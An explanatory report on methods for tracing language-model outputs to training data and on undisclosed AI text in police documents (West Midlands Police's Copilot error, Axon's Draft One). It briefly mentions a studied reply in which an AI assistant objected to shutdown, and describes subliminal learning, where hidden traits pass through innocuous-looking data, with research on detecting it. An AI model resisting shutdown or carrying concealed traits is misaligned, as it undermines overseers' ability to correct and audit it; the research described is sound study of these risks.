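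Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output or as support for it. The calculation illustrates this, because a model that had learned to do such sums would write the same line as one that had memorized it. A model may also have learned a matched fact from a different document. The method misses documents that taught the model a fact in different words, so a fact with no match may still have come from the training data.

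A match is more informative when the phrase is rare and wrong. Snoswell and colleagues could trace "vegetative electron microscopy" only to a probable dataset. With an index of GPT-3's training data, they could have listed every page that contained the phrase. The model would be unlikely to have invented such a phrase independently, although the list still wouldn't show which pages had influenced it.

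### Estimating a document's influence

The removal test checks whether the model would have given a different answer if a document had been absent from its training. *Influence functions*, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining the model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

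Let $\theta^*$ be the weights after training, $z_m$ a training document, and $f$ the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of the answer "Paris". The influence of the document on $f$ is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^*)$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $\mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^*)$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the document's text. Its gradient, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each weight increased. Training moves the weights the other way, hence the minus sign.
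- $\nabla_\theta f$ gives the rate at which $f$ would rise as each weight increased. The symbol $\top$ means that the formula multiplies the two lists of rates together and adds up the results, after adjusting for $H$.
- $H$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves around $\theta^*$. Where it curves sharply, the other documents hold the weights in place, and a single document can move them only slightly. Multiplying by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, accounts for this resistance.

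Suppose a model has one weight, with $\nabla f = 2$, $\nabla \mathcal{L} = -3$ and $H = 6$. The influence is $-(2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times -3) = 1$. Removing one of $N$ documents changes $f$ by about $-\mathcal{I}_f/N$, so with 1,000 documents, $f$ would fall by about 0.001. If changing the weight raised the loss on the other documents ten times as much ($H = 60$), $f$ would fall by about 0.0001.

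This calculation is enormous for a real model: with 8 billion weights, $H$ has 64 billion billion entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as unrelated and approximates each layer's part of $H$ using two much smaller matrices. They still needed a gradient for every document they considered, so they searched only part of the training data and probably missed some of the most influential passages.

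The formula also assumes that training has settled on a single best set of weights, which doesn't happen with large models. Earlier studies had found that influence functions poorly predict the effect of actually removing training data from neural networks. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimated a narrower quantity, which is how the finished model would change if one document counted slightly more, with a penalty for moving far from its current weights and outputs. Their estimates matched this quantity about as well as those from much slower methods. They did not test how well it reflects what happens during training, so a high score is weaker evidence than retraining without the document would be.

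Their results suggest that single documents seldom explain an answer, because influence was spread over many passages. For a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down, the most influential passage for the 52-billion-parameter model was a scene from a novel about the computer Hal. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". A passage had a noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer.

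### Influential passages that do not state the fact

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind, extended this kind of analysis to a full training set. It introduced a method called TrackStar and applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and its 365 million training passages (160 billion tokens). The researchers compressed each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, but the resulting index still took up 87 terabytes.

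They then compared TrackStar's top passages for 5,415 facts with those from BM25, a standard formula for searching by shared words. BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact. It scored 0.687 and TrackStar 0.338, on a scale where 1 means the fact always appears in the first result and 0.5 means it always first appears in the second. To measure influence, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. By this measure, TrackStar's passages had more than 2.5 times the effect of BM25's.

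Some of the influential passages seem to have supported a guess. The model correctly answered "Addis Ababa" when completing a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye had died, but the top-ranked passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have associated the first name with Ethiopia and guessed its capital. Other results were noise, such as a podcast listing returned for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit.

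The extra training step can understate a passage's influence. If the model has already learned a fact well, training on another passage that states it changes the model little, even if the model originally learned the fact from similar passages. Chang and colleagues mention this effect as a possible reason why passages stating very common facts ranked low. They also found that the influential passages and the ones stating the fact overlapped more in larger models and later in training, so the gap may be smaller in current models, though it remained in the largest model they tested.

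An investigator therefore cannot use a low influence score to rule out a document, or a high one to conclude that the document supports the claim. The method is more useful for understanding mistakes. For 28.5% of the 1,592 facts the model got wrong, a passage among the top results supported the model's answer, and many of those answers were acceptable alternatives. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the expected answer was Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park. For most of the wrong answers, the top passages matched only part of the fact, which suggests that the model was guessing.

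Researchers have not yet settled on a reliable method. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) describe finding the most influential data as a "fundamental open problem". Their method adjusts the model towards and away from a generated text, then checks which training examples the adjusted model predicts better or worse. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues for judging these methods by how well they help developers make training decisions. A method could pass that test and still be too imprecise to settle a dispute about the source of one sentence.

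### Training a model to name its sources

Developers can also link facts to documents during training. In *source-aware training*, they attach an identifier to each document and teach the model to give it with its answer. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues tried this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), using a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 100,000 synthetic documents about invented people.

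The model saw every document in training, but the researchers taught it to cite using only half of them and tested it with questions about the other half. When the document's identifier followed every sentence in training, the model answered 88.8% of these questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. Repeating the identifiers added about 80% to the amount of training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Placing the identifier only at the end of each document failed unless the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier.

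Real documents are harder, because they overlap and state facts in many ways. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used titles as identifiers and further trained models on Wikipedia pages, web pages from Common Crawl, scientific papers from arXiv, and fictional documents. Appending each document's title to its text had little effect on most tasks. The researchers then generated questions and answers that restated each document's facts and linked them to its title, which added seven times as much text as the original documents contained. The table gives citation precision, the percentage of citations that were right, for the 7-billion-parameter model and for GPT-4.1, which received only a few examples of how to cite.

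| Source of the questions | 7B model, title appended | 7B model, trained to cite | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Common Crawl | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| arXiv papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Fictional documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | not tested |

GPT-4.1 scored 93 out of 100 for its answers about the scientific papers without naming any of the expected papers. This is a clear case of a model that can answer correctly but cannot name the source documents. Wikipedia is an exception, probably because its titles are often just the name of the subject. The comparison with the smaller model is somewhat unfair, since that model could choose only from a list of real titles and GPT-4.1 had no such list.

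Even after the extra training, at least two-thirds of the smaller model's citations were wrong. Restricting the model to real titles stops it from inventing documents, but a wrong citation then looks as credible as a correct one. In a separate test on the fictional documents alone, precision reached 46.7%, and it was still about 40% where the title gave little clue to the content. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned real links between facts and titles. Performance was still improving at the largest amount of added text they tried, so more text might raise these figures.

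Even a correct citation may not identify where the model learned a claim. For Wikipedia and Common Crawl, the researchers counted a citation as correct if the document supported the claim. The model had probably been trained on many of these pages before anyone attached titles to them, so it may have learned the fact earlier, from another page, and learned only the title in the new training. The cited document would still be useful as support for the claim.

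*DebugLM* labels whole datasets instead of individual documents. It trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets. When the prompt included a special marker, the models added the name of a dataset to each answer. On held-out questions, the label was right about 96% of the time. With a separate label for each of 199 invented authors, the method still outperformed the search-based methods it was tested against.

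This accuracy may not come from any memory of training. The five datasets covered different material, such as medical advice and fictional authors, so a model could often infer the right label from the topic. A small classifier trained on the same data was slightly more accurate, at about 98%. The developers tried to rule out such shortcuts by making the model answer with a single letter, and its labels remained accurate. But the model's input still included the question, which may have been enough to identify the topic.

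The labels also cover only the datasets that the developers tagged. Both models had already learned from a vast amount of untagged text, so a model that had learned a medical fact from that text might well name the medical dataset as its source. The developers acknowledge that the method requires further training to work on existing models, and that nobody knows whether it would scale to millions of overlapping sources. They also warn that someone could deliberately train a model to give false labels.

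### A fact that many documents state

Thousands of training pages may state the same tax rate, which is a problem for each method. Text matching finds too many pages, and OLMoTrace shows a random sample of ten. If an investigator treated one of the ten as the source, a second search might point to a different page.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested influence estimates in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each one. Each method ranked the training documents, and its score was the share of a fact's $N$ documents that appeared in the top $N$. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the score of a method called TRAK fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and that of another, EK-FAC, fell from 0.70 to 0.45.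 TRAK's score fell almost to zero when they added irrelevant documents worded like the test question.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how these methods score a document. Only a few tokens in it state the fact, but the methods average over all of them. The usual measure of loss also gives little weight to tokens that the model predicts confidently. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token, then

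$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{nlo}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{nlo}}$ an alternative based on the odds of the token, $p/(1-p)$. At $p = 0.99$, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the alternative one. The better the model has learned a fact, the fainter the signal from the words that state it.

Switching to the alternative loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the scores by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one test with 50 documents per fact, a simple gradient method went from 0.01 to a perfect 1.00. Changing the loss also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts, where the researchers checked the results by retraining. This is progress, but the invented facts had unusual names, and BM25, which only compares words, already did well on them. Tracing a common fact through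 trillions of tokens of ordinary prose would be much harder.

Even a better ranking would not single out one document, because removing any one page would change almost nothing, as with the capital of France. The influence formula also handles groups of documents poorly. It predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' individual effects, so it could badly underestimate the group's effect when each member's effect is close to zero.

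Labels avoid the problem only if the sources don't overlap. Khalifa and colleagues placed each fact in exactly one document, and Huang and colleagues merged near-duplicates before training. A dataset label works however many times a fact appears within the dataset, but if the fact is in several datasets, a single label is arbitrary. When questions needed facts from two sources, *DebugLM* produced both correct labels somewhere in ten sampled answers at least 99.6% of the time. But each source supplied a different part of the answer, and labeling those parts is easier than dividing credit for a fact that both sources contain.

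Being unable to trace a common fact to training data matters less than it might seem, because anyone who doubts the fact can look for a source that supports it. If the benefits office's model learned the old income limit from hundreds of web pages, naming one of them would not help the office correct its letters.

### A trait that the training data never mention

The opposite difficulty arises when no document mentions what the model learned. In *subliminal learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard replies that contain anything other than numbers and separators, then train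 a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chooses cats, with replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Text matching is useless here because the numbers contain no words about cats. It might even lead the investigator to the wrong data by matching the student's sentence to a web page from earlier training.

Influence functions should do better, since they depend on a document's effect on the weights and not on its subject. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested this with three models and three animals for each. They ranked the training data by estimated influence and trained new students on different parts of the ranking. In one Qwen model, training on the top 10% of tokens produced the same preference for dogs as training on the whole dataset. The ranking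 was much less informative for elephants in the same model. When they ranked whole number sequences instead of single tokens, the best method, EK-FAC, had no detectable success in three of the nine combinations of model and animal. They found no consistent explanation for the differences.

These tests also gave the methods an advantage, because the researchers knew which trait to look for. The formula needs an $f$, and an investigator who has not noticed the model's preference for dogs has nothing to put there. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, try to remove this requirement. They have one teacher produce datasets for several different tasks, train a separate copy of the original model on each, and compare the changes in the weights. Skills such as coding should change the weights by different amounts in different tasks, while the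 hidden trait should change them in much the same way every time. Their estimate of the trait's direction is

$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta} \rVert}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ measures how much the changes vary between tasks. Applying $S^{-1}$ shrinks whatever varies, and dividing by the length $\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta} \rVert$ leaves only a direction.

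The method recovered the animal preferences without any information about them. When Egan and colleagues pushed the model far along this direction, it began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which made the trait easy to recognize. However, the method returns a direction even when there is no trait, so someone has to inspect the result. The method also requires several datasets from the same teacher and the ability to train copies of the model. It identifies what the model learned from the teacher but not which document was responsible.

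None of the three studies of built-in labels tested subliminal learning. A dataset label would probably fail there, because the model learns to attach the label to answers that resemble those in the dataset, and a sentence about cats does not resemble a list of numbers.

Researchers disagree about how often subliminal learning happens outside experiments. Egan and colleagues call it a general phenomenon and demonstrate it on seven new tasks. They cite a proof by Cloud and colleagues that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The proof does not imply that the student will move far enough to show the trait. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a form of training that adjusts only a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended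 on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training but in only 12.9% without one, close to the original model's 8.9%.

Subliminal learning probably does not explain most of a model's factual claims. It matters more for biases and other dispositions. There, an auditor who reads the training data and finds nothing suspicious cannot conclude that the data were harmless.

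### What outsiders can find out about closed models

All three methods depend on the developer. Text matching requires the training data, influence estimates also require the weights, and labels require control over training. A deployer that uses a closed model through an online service has none of these. For text matching, the main obstacle is access rather than cost, since OLMoTrace searches trillions of tokens in seconds on a single server without specialized AI chips. Liu and colleagues say OLMoTrace's method would work for any model whose provider holds the full training data. But they note that it can expose copyrighted, personal or toxic material, which gives a company reasons not to offer it.

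Outsiders can search public collections such as Common Crawl, which many developers use. A match gives them a possible source, but they usually cannot confirm that the developer kept that page after filtering. Finding no match means little, because the model may have learned from licensed or private text.

Some laws now require developers to describe their training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training" (quoted in Huang et al.). The European Commission's template requires providers to name large public datasets and list the web domains that supplied the most scraped text, but not individual pages. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market on that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August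 2026.

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of items, the period of collection, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal information. Like the EU rule, it covers the training data as a whole and does not require a developer to explain any particular answer.

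Huang and colleagues see the EU rules as a motive for research on tracing answers to training data, but a developer can comply without being able to trace anything. The benefits office would learn little from a summary, because nearly any large collection of web pages is likely to include some with last year's income limit.

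## Police documents whose AI origin was undisclosed or unrecorded

An investigator can ask for a log or a training document only after learning that a model was involved. In October 2025, West Midlands Police, an English force, gave officials a report containing a false statement from Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, and its chief constable twice gave Parliament a wrong account of the statement's source. Some American police departments, by contrast, knew that officers were writing reports with Axon's AI product Draft One, but it did not save its drafts, so nobody could show which words in a finished report had come from the software.

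### A football match that never took place

Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025 with no away supporters in the ground. Birmingham City Council's Safety Advisory Group, which includes the police and other local bodies, had advised the ban on the recommendation of West Midlands Police. The force had at first planned to admit Maccabi fans, but reversed this plan largely because of its view of the disorder in Amsterdam a year earlier, when Maccabi played Ajax.

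The prime minister called the ban wrong, and the group's chair asked the police to set out their information in writing for another meeting. The police report listed a game against West Ham United on 9 November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent match in the UK, but no such match took place. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that Maccabi's last match in Britain was against Chelsea and that he had attended it.

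Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, reviewed the case for the home secretary. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, complained that press reports were running separate events together. His letter, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) and a letter from the chief constable, Guildford (2026), give the following sequence. (In British policing, a gold commander sets the strategy for an operation and a silver commander plans how to carry it out.)

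| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 September | An intelligence manager uses Copilot to research Maccabi's last match in the UK and emails the result to the silver commander. |
| 17 September | The manager reports the result at the first meeting of the operation's commanders. |
| 1 October | A chief inspector discusses the Amsterdam match with Dutch police on a video call. |
| 7 October | The police brief the advisory group orally. |
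| 10 October | The gold commander sends the group's chair a letter with inaccurate claims about Amsterdam. |
| 16 October | The group advises the ban. |
| 24 October | The group meets to consider the question afresh, with the written report that cites the false match. |

The group advised the ban eight days before it received the briefing of 24 October, so the briefing can only have supported keeping the ban. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) nevertheless wrote in August 2026 that the briefing "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans".

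The Copilot search that produced the false match took place while the force still intended to admit the fans. This timing also makes it less likely that the police ran the search to justify a ban. The chair of the Home Affairs Committee, the group of MPs that examined the case, had told the police it looked as though they had searched for material for that purpose. The committee did conclude that the force had selected the evidence as a whole in a partial way to justify the ban.

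However, inaccurate material from AI reached the advisory group's chair before the ban. The Committee found that some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search. It also saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query, but it did not publish a list of those claims. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, but thought the commanders must have had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

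It is therefore unclear how much AI contributed to the ban. The police also had intelligence about calls for local people to arm themselves before the match, and they remembered serious disorder by Legia Warsaw fans in 2023. The false match probably mattered little to the ban, but it became important because of what happened when MPs asked about its source.

### Three accounts of its origin

Craig Guildford, the chief constable, first answered that question on 1 December 2025, when he told the Committee that the match was wrong and came from "some social media scraping", meaning the automated collection of posts. Paul Kohler, an MP on the Committee, suggested that officers had done an AI search and put the result straight into the report. Guildford replied, "No, not at all," according to UK Parliament's transcript.

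Guildford gave a different account on 6 January 2026. The Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records him saying that an officer had found nothing about Maccabi in the football intelligence system that police forces share, and had then googled the club's last match. When the chair asked whether the officer had used Google's AI function, Guildford said he had been told it was just a Google search. He also told the Committee, "We do not use AI", and his assistant chief constable, Mike O'Hara, agreed that nobody had used it in this case.

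Six days later, Guildford wrote to the Committee that the match had come from Copilot. Radio Royal's *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence* quotes his "profound apology" and his statement that he had honestly believed the Google explanation, which others had given him as he prepared for the hearing.

Cooke's inspectors had learned the match's true origin from someone who knew it, so they did not need to detect it from the text. They collected about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. Guildford told them that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. But another interviewee from the force told them "in clear terms" that the match came from a Copilot search, and described it as "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a false statement that a model presents as fact.

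The Google explanation was wrong, but it referred to a real search. In a letter of 15 January, Guildford explained that the force's football officer had run a Google search and the intelligence manager had separately used Copilot. Somebody had apparently confused the two. This is an easy mistake to make four months later, when several people have handled a sentence and nobody has recorded its source.

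The same letter shows that the force had kept enough of a record to date the Copilot search to 5 September, name the officer who received the result, and identify the plan and the meeting where it appeared next. The letter does not state whether the original email mentioned Copilot. If it did, the force's own files contained evidence of the claim's AI origin throughout both hearings. Otherwise, the files could show when the claim had arrived but not that a model had written it.

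Guildford said he did not learn about Copilot until 9 January, and the Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it. But it strongly criticised how he came to be wrong. Others in the force had disclosed the use of AI internally by 6 January, so he and O'Hara should have received an accurate briefing. An MP had also asked him directly about AI on 1 December, and the Committee thought his failure to look into the evidence before he returned showed "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". It concluded that the force had failed to do even basic due diligence on the information it received.

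Checking the match would not have required any knowledge of AI. Kohler asked why the force had not telephoned the Metropolitan Police, which would have policed a match at West Ham. Guildford answered that this piece of information was irrelevant. The shared football system held nothing about Maccabi in Britain because, as the national lead for football policing explained, the club had played there without any recorded incidents. That blank result was useful evidence about the fans, but the force left it out and cited a match that had not happened.

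Cooke also found a weakness in the process, because some material in the report had not gone through the force's intelligence unit and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no part in preparing it. A sentence from Copilot could therefore appear in the report alongside properly assessed intelligence and look no different. Neither Cooke's letter nor the Committee's report reproduces the prompt or Copilot's reply, so outsiders still cannot tell whether Copilot misread a real page or made up the match it described.

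### The call for which no original notes survive

The force lost a more important record, but AI was not involved. The video call with Dutch police on 1 October was the "tipping point" for the ban, according to a review by the national football policing unit. Nobody recorded the call. The chief inspector who took part made notes by hand, typed them into an email on 9 October and threw the originals away. He told MPs that he had been speaking informally with fellow professionals, as he commonly did when planning large operations.

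The Dutch police later disputed much of what the force attributed to them. Cooke could not establish exactly what they had said or how the chief inspector had understood it, because there was no recording, the notes were no longer available, and the surviving documents and accounts differed.

The notes might have settled where one false claim came from. The report of 24 October stated that Maccabi fans had thrown innocent members of the public into a river. The Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors almost the reverse, that a group apparently made up of pro-Palestinian protesters had thrown one Maccabi supporter into a canal. Guildford had told MPs that the river claim came from the call, but a version of it also appears in the letter of 10 October, among the claims that the Committee thought questionable and attributed partly to an AI search. The error could have started with a misunderstanding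 on the call, with somebody's later summary, or with Copilot. If the notes had mentioned people in the river, that would have been evidence that the error started on the call.

The number of Dutch officers is just as hard to trace. The report stated that 5,000 had been deployed in Amsterdam over several days. The Dutch police told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 on the call as the figure for a match in Paris. The force's own records gave about 2,000. Guildford described the 5,000 as his silver commander's "professional assumption" about the number needed over three or four days. On his account, a person estimated the number and the report presented it as fact, which was as misleading to a reader as the West Ham match.

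Recordings of the advisory group's meetings, by contrast, resolved several disputes. Cooke could compare what officers had said on 7 and 16 October with what they had written on 10 and 24 October, and found the serious inaccuracies only in the written documents. The recordings were also better evidence than the minutes. The minutes for 7 October include the words "in absence of intelligence", which MPs took as an admission that the police had no intelligence to support a ban. Guildford's letter quotes the rest of the sentence, which is about the officer having no concerns over Aston Villa's fans.

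### Consequences for the force and its staff

Cooke's letter reached the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, on 14 January. She told the Commons the same day that she did not have confidence in the chief constable, as Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026) records. Guildford announced his retirement two days later, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar*.

His temporary successor turned off Copilot across the force on his first day. Briefly's *Copilot banged up after AI hallucinates football violence* quotes him as saying that he wanted the case concluded and a wider policy in place before restoring it. Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026) reported that the suspension still applied on 5 March. The precaution was understandable, but the Committee had seen evidence that the intelligence manager's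 use of Copilot was already unauthorised. Staff can also paste in text from a public chatbot, which the force would find just as hard to recognise.

The police conduct investigation had reached no outcome when the IOPC last reported on it, on 26 August 2026. Investigators had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. They had sent notices of investigation for possible gross misconduct to Guildford, a senior officer and a member of staff, and for possible misconduct to two other officers. The notices do not mean that anyone will face disciplinary proceedings.

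The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. The senior officer allegedly failed to ensure that the report was accurate when compiling it, and Guildford may have failed to scrutinise it properly. Because each allegation concerns a person's failure to check, the investigators need to know who handled the sentence and when, which the emails and plans can show. They don't need to discover why Copilot produced the match.

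### A product that discarded its drafts

Axon, the largest supplier of body-worn cameras to American police, also sells them report-writing software called Draft One. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera but does not analyse the video. A variant of ChatGPT then turns the transcript into a first-person account of the incident, with bracketed gaps for the officer to fill where the transcript lacks information the report needs. The officer edits the text, signs a statement that it is accurate, and can paste it into the department's records system.

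In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated Draft One, Axon's AI tool for writing police reports. EFF opposes AI-written police reports, but it drew its main findings from police records and Axon's own manuals and statements. It found that Draft One saved neither its first draft nor the officer's later versions. The draft was lost if the officer copied the text into another company's records system and closed the browser window.

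Axon designed Draft One not to keep its drafts. At a recorded discussion, a senior product manager said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and lawyers. He seems to have meant that a saved draft is another document that courts or defence lawyers could demand. A colleague argued that an officer who types a report in a word processor doesn't have to keep every draft either. EFF replied that a typed draft has one author, while a Draft One report combines the work of the officer and Axon's software. The reply is persuasive because the software's draft is the only direct evidence of what the software produced from the recording, whereas an officer's discarded wording usually reveals little.

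Two of EFF's examples show why a missing AI draft could matter in court. Someone may say "yeah" throughout a conversation just to show that they are listening, and a report could record this as agreement or even a confession. Or a report may state that a suspect "made a threatening gesture". The software cannot detect gestures, so either the officer added the sentence or the model inferred it from the dialogue. Without the draft, only the officer's memory can settle which. EFF also warns that an officer whose testimony contradicts the report could blame the AI for the discrepancy, and that this would be hard to disprove.

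The officer's signature partly addresses this problem. In the standard statement, the officer confirms that he or she has reviewed the report in detail, believes it matches his or her recollection, and is willing to testify to it. An officer who signed without reading would be in much the same position as the lawyers in *Mata*, who were responsible for their filings regardless of what ChatGPT had written. The camera recording can also show whether the suspect said "yeah", if the department still has it.

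But a signature doesn't show how often the software makes a particular mistake. A department would need to compare many drafts with their recordings to learn that, and EFF found no drafts to compare. Without drafts, a supervisor also couldn't see whether officers were correcting errors or approving whatever the software wrote.

### What the audit log recorded

Draft One had an audit log, which Axon promoted as a safeguard. The log recorded when an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings. These entries could show that an officer had used AI on a particular report, but they contained none of the text.

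Even listing the affected reports was hard. EFF read the manuals to mean that a department might have to go through its officers' logs one by one. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they could not create a list. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025 because it required a disclosure naming Draft One at the end of each report and could search for the words.

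Axon had better records than its customers. When a journalist asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for their AI-drafted reports, an Axon employee first told the department that it would have to search each user's log. The employee then wrote that Axon tracked internally which reports used Draft One, and exported the data for the department.

### Two state laws and a revised product

Utah and California passed laws on AI-written police reports in 2025. As EFF summarises them, Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer on any police report that contains AI-generated text, and requires the officer to certify that they checked the report for accuracy. California's SB 524 also requires disclosure, and it makes departments keep the first draft so that a judge or defence lawyer can compare it with the final report. It also bans vendors from selling or sharing the information that police give to the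 AI.

A Utah department can therefore comply without being able to show who wrote a particular sentence, but a California department cannot. When the governor signed SB 524, EFF pointed out that police using Draft One, as it then worked, would have to save the drafts themselves or stop using it.

Axon has since changed the product. Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes a feature that saves the original draft, planned for release in December 2025, and attributes this feature to new legislation. The guide also describes a report listing all use of Draft One in an organisation, which would have spared Lafayette and Frederick much of their trouble. The log now records when somebody downloads or deletes a saved draft.

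The new feature, however, is available only to American police and is off until a department turns it on. Axon says it is off by default because departments need time to update their record-keeping policies. A department can also set it to delete each draft when the camera recording behind it is deleted. The text of SB 524 that EFF quoted before the bill passed required departments to keep the draft for as long as the final report. A department that deletes recordings after two years and keeps reports for ten would lose the drafts eight years early, and Axon warns departments in this position not to use the setting.

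A saved draft may also not show where the threatening gesture came from. Officers can now type or dictate extra details for the software to include when it writes the draft. The log shows that an officer did this, but the system does not store the words, so part of the prompt is missing. If the gesture appears in the saved draft and the recording contains nothing about it, it may have come from the officer's notes or from the model.

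Other optional settings are meant to make officers read the text. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim that an international spy network turned out to be highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Another requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer could meet the target without correcting anything. By default, Draft One does not draft reports on felonies or incidents that led to an arrest, though a department can lift both restrictions.

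Some prosecutors have refused AI-written reports to avoid the problem. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police in a memo that it would not accept them for now. The policy still depends on officers disclosing their AI use, because AI text pasted into a report looks the same as text an officer typed.

Saving drafts would have done little for West Midlands Police, because Copilot supplied a sentence rather than drafting their report. That sentence went through an email, a plan and a meeting before a different person put it in the document. A rule like Utah's might have helped, but only if the officer who compiled the report knew that the sentence came from Copilot. The first email would have needed a label, and everyone who copied the sentence would have had to copy the label too. With Draft One, by contrast, a court can learn from a disclaimer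 that a report contains AI text, but only the draft and a record of the officer's notes could show which parts the model had added.

### What a mark of AI origin would have added

Software can also mark AI text automatically. *Content credentials* are signed records attached to a file that can show what tool created it and how it was later changed. They work best while the file stays intact. When an officer copies a paragraph from Draft One into another system, or a sentence from Copilot into an email, the credentials normally aren't copied with it.

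A *watermark* is in the wording, so it can survive copying. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to choose from the favoured half. Anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. Suppose they make up 50% of ordinary text and 60% of watermarked text. A watermarked 400-token police report would then have 240 favoured tokens instead of about 200, and fewer than one in 20,000 ordinary texts of that length would have that many by chance. A watermarked 30-token sentence would have 18 instead of 15, but about 18% of ordinary sentences of that length would have at least that many.

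The West Ham sentence was about that short and consisted mostly of names and a date, which leave a model little choice of words, so a watermark would probably have gone undetected. A watermark might have worked on an unedited Draft One report, but an officer's rewriting would weaken the signal, and the test would give a probability for a passage, not identify the author of each phrase.

Even a perfect mark would identify only the tool. It would not show whether Copilot had taken the match from a web page, or whether a Draft One sentence came from the recording, the officer's notes or the model alone. A correct answer from Copilot, naming Chelsea, would have carried the same mark as the false one. The mark could have prompted somebody to check the match, but they would still have had to ask the Metropolitan Police whether it took place.

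## Whether responsibility depends on a traceable record

In the West Midlands case, investigators can judge people's conduct without explaining Copilot's error, but other cases may be harder. Philosophers and social scientists have long argued that computer systems can leave nobody responsible for a harm or put the blame on the wrong person. A claim with no traceable source looks like an example, though "responsible" has several meanings, and a missing record affects some much more than others.

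### Explaining, deserving blame and paying

An organisation is *answerable* if it has to explain what it did, *blameworthy* if it deserves criticism for it, and *liable* if it has to pay for the harm or repair it. People often confuse these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing only on liability overlooks other useful aspects of responsibility, such as answerability.

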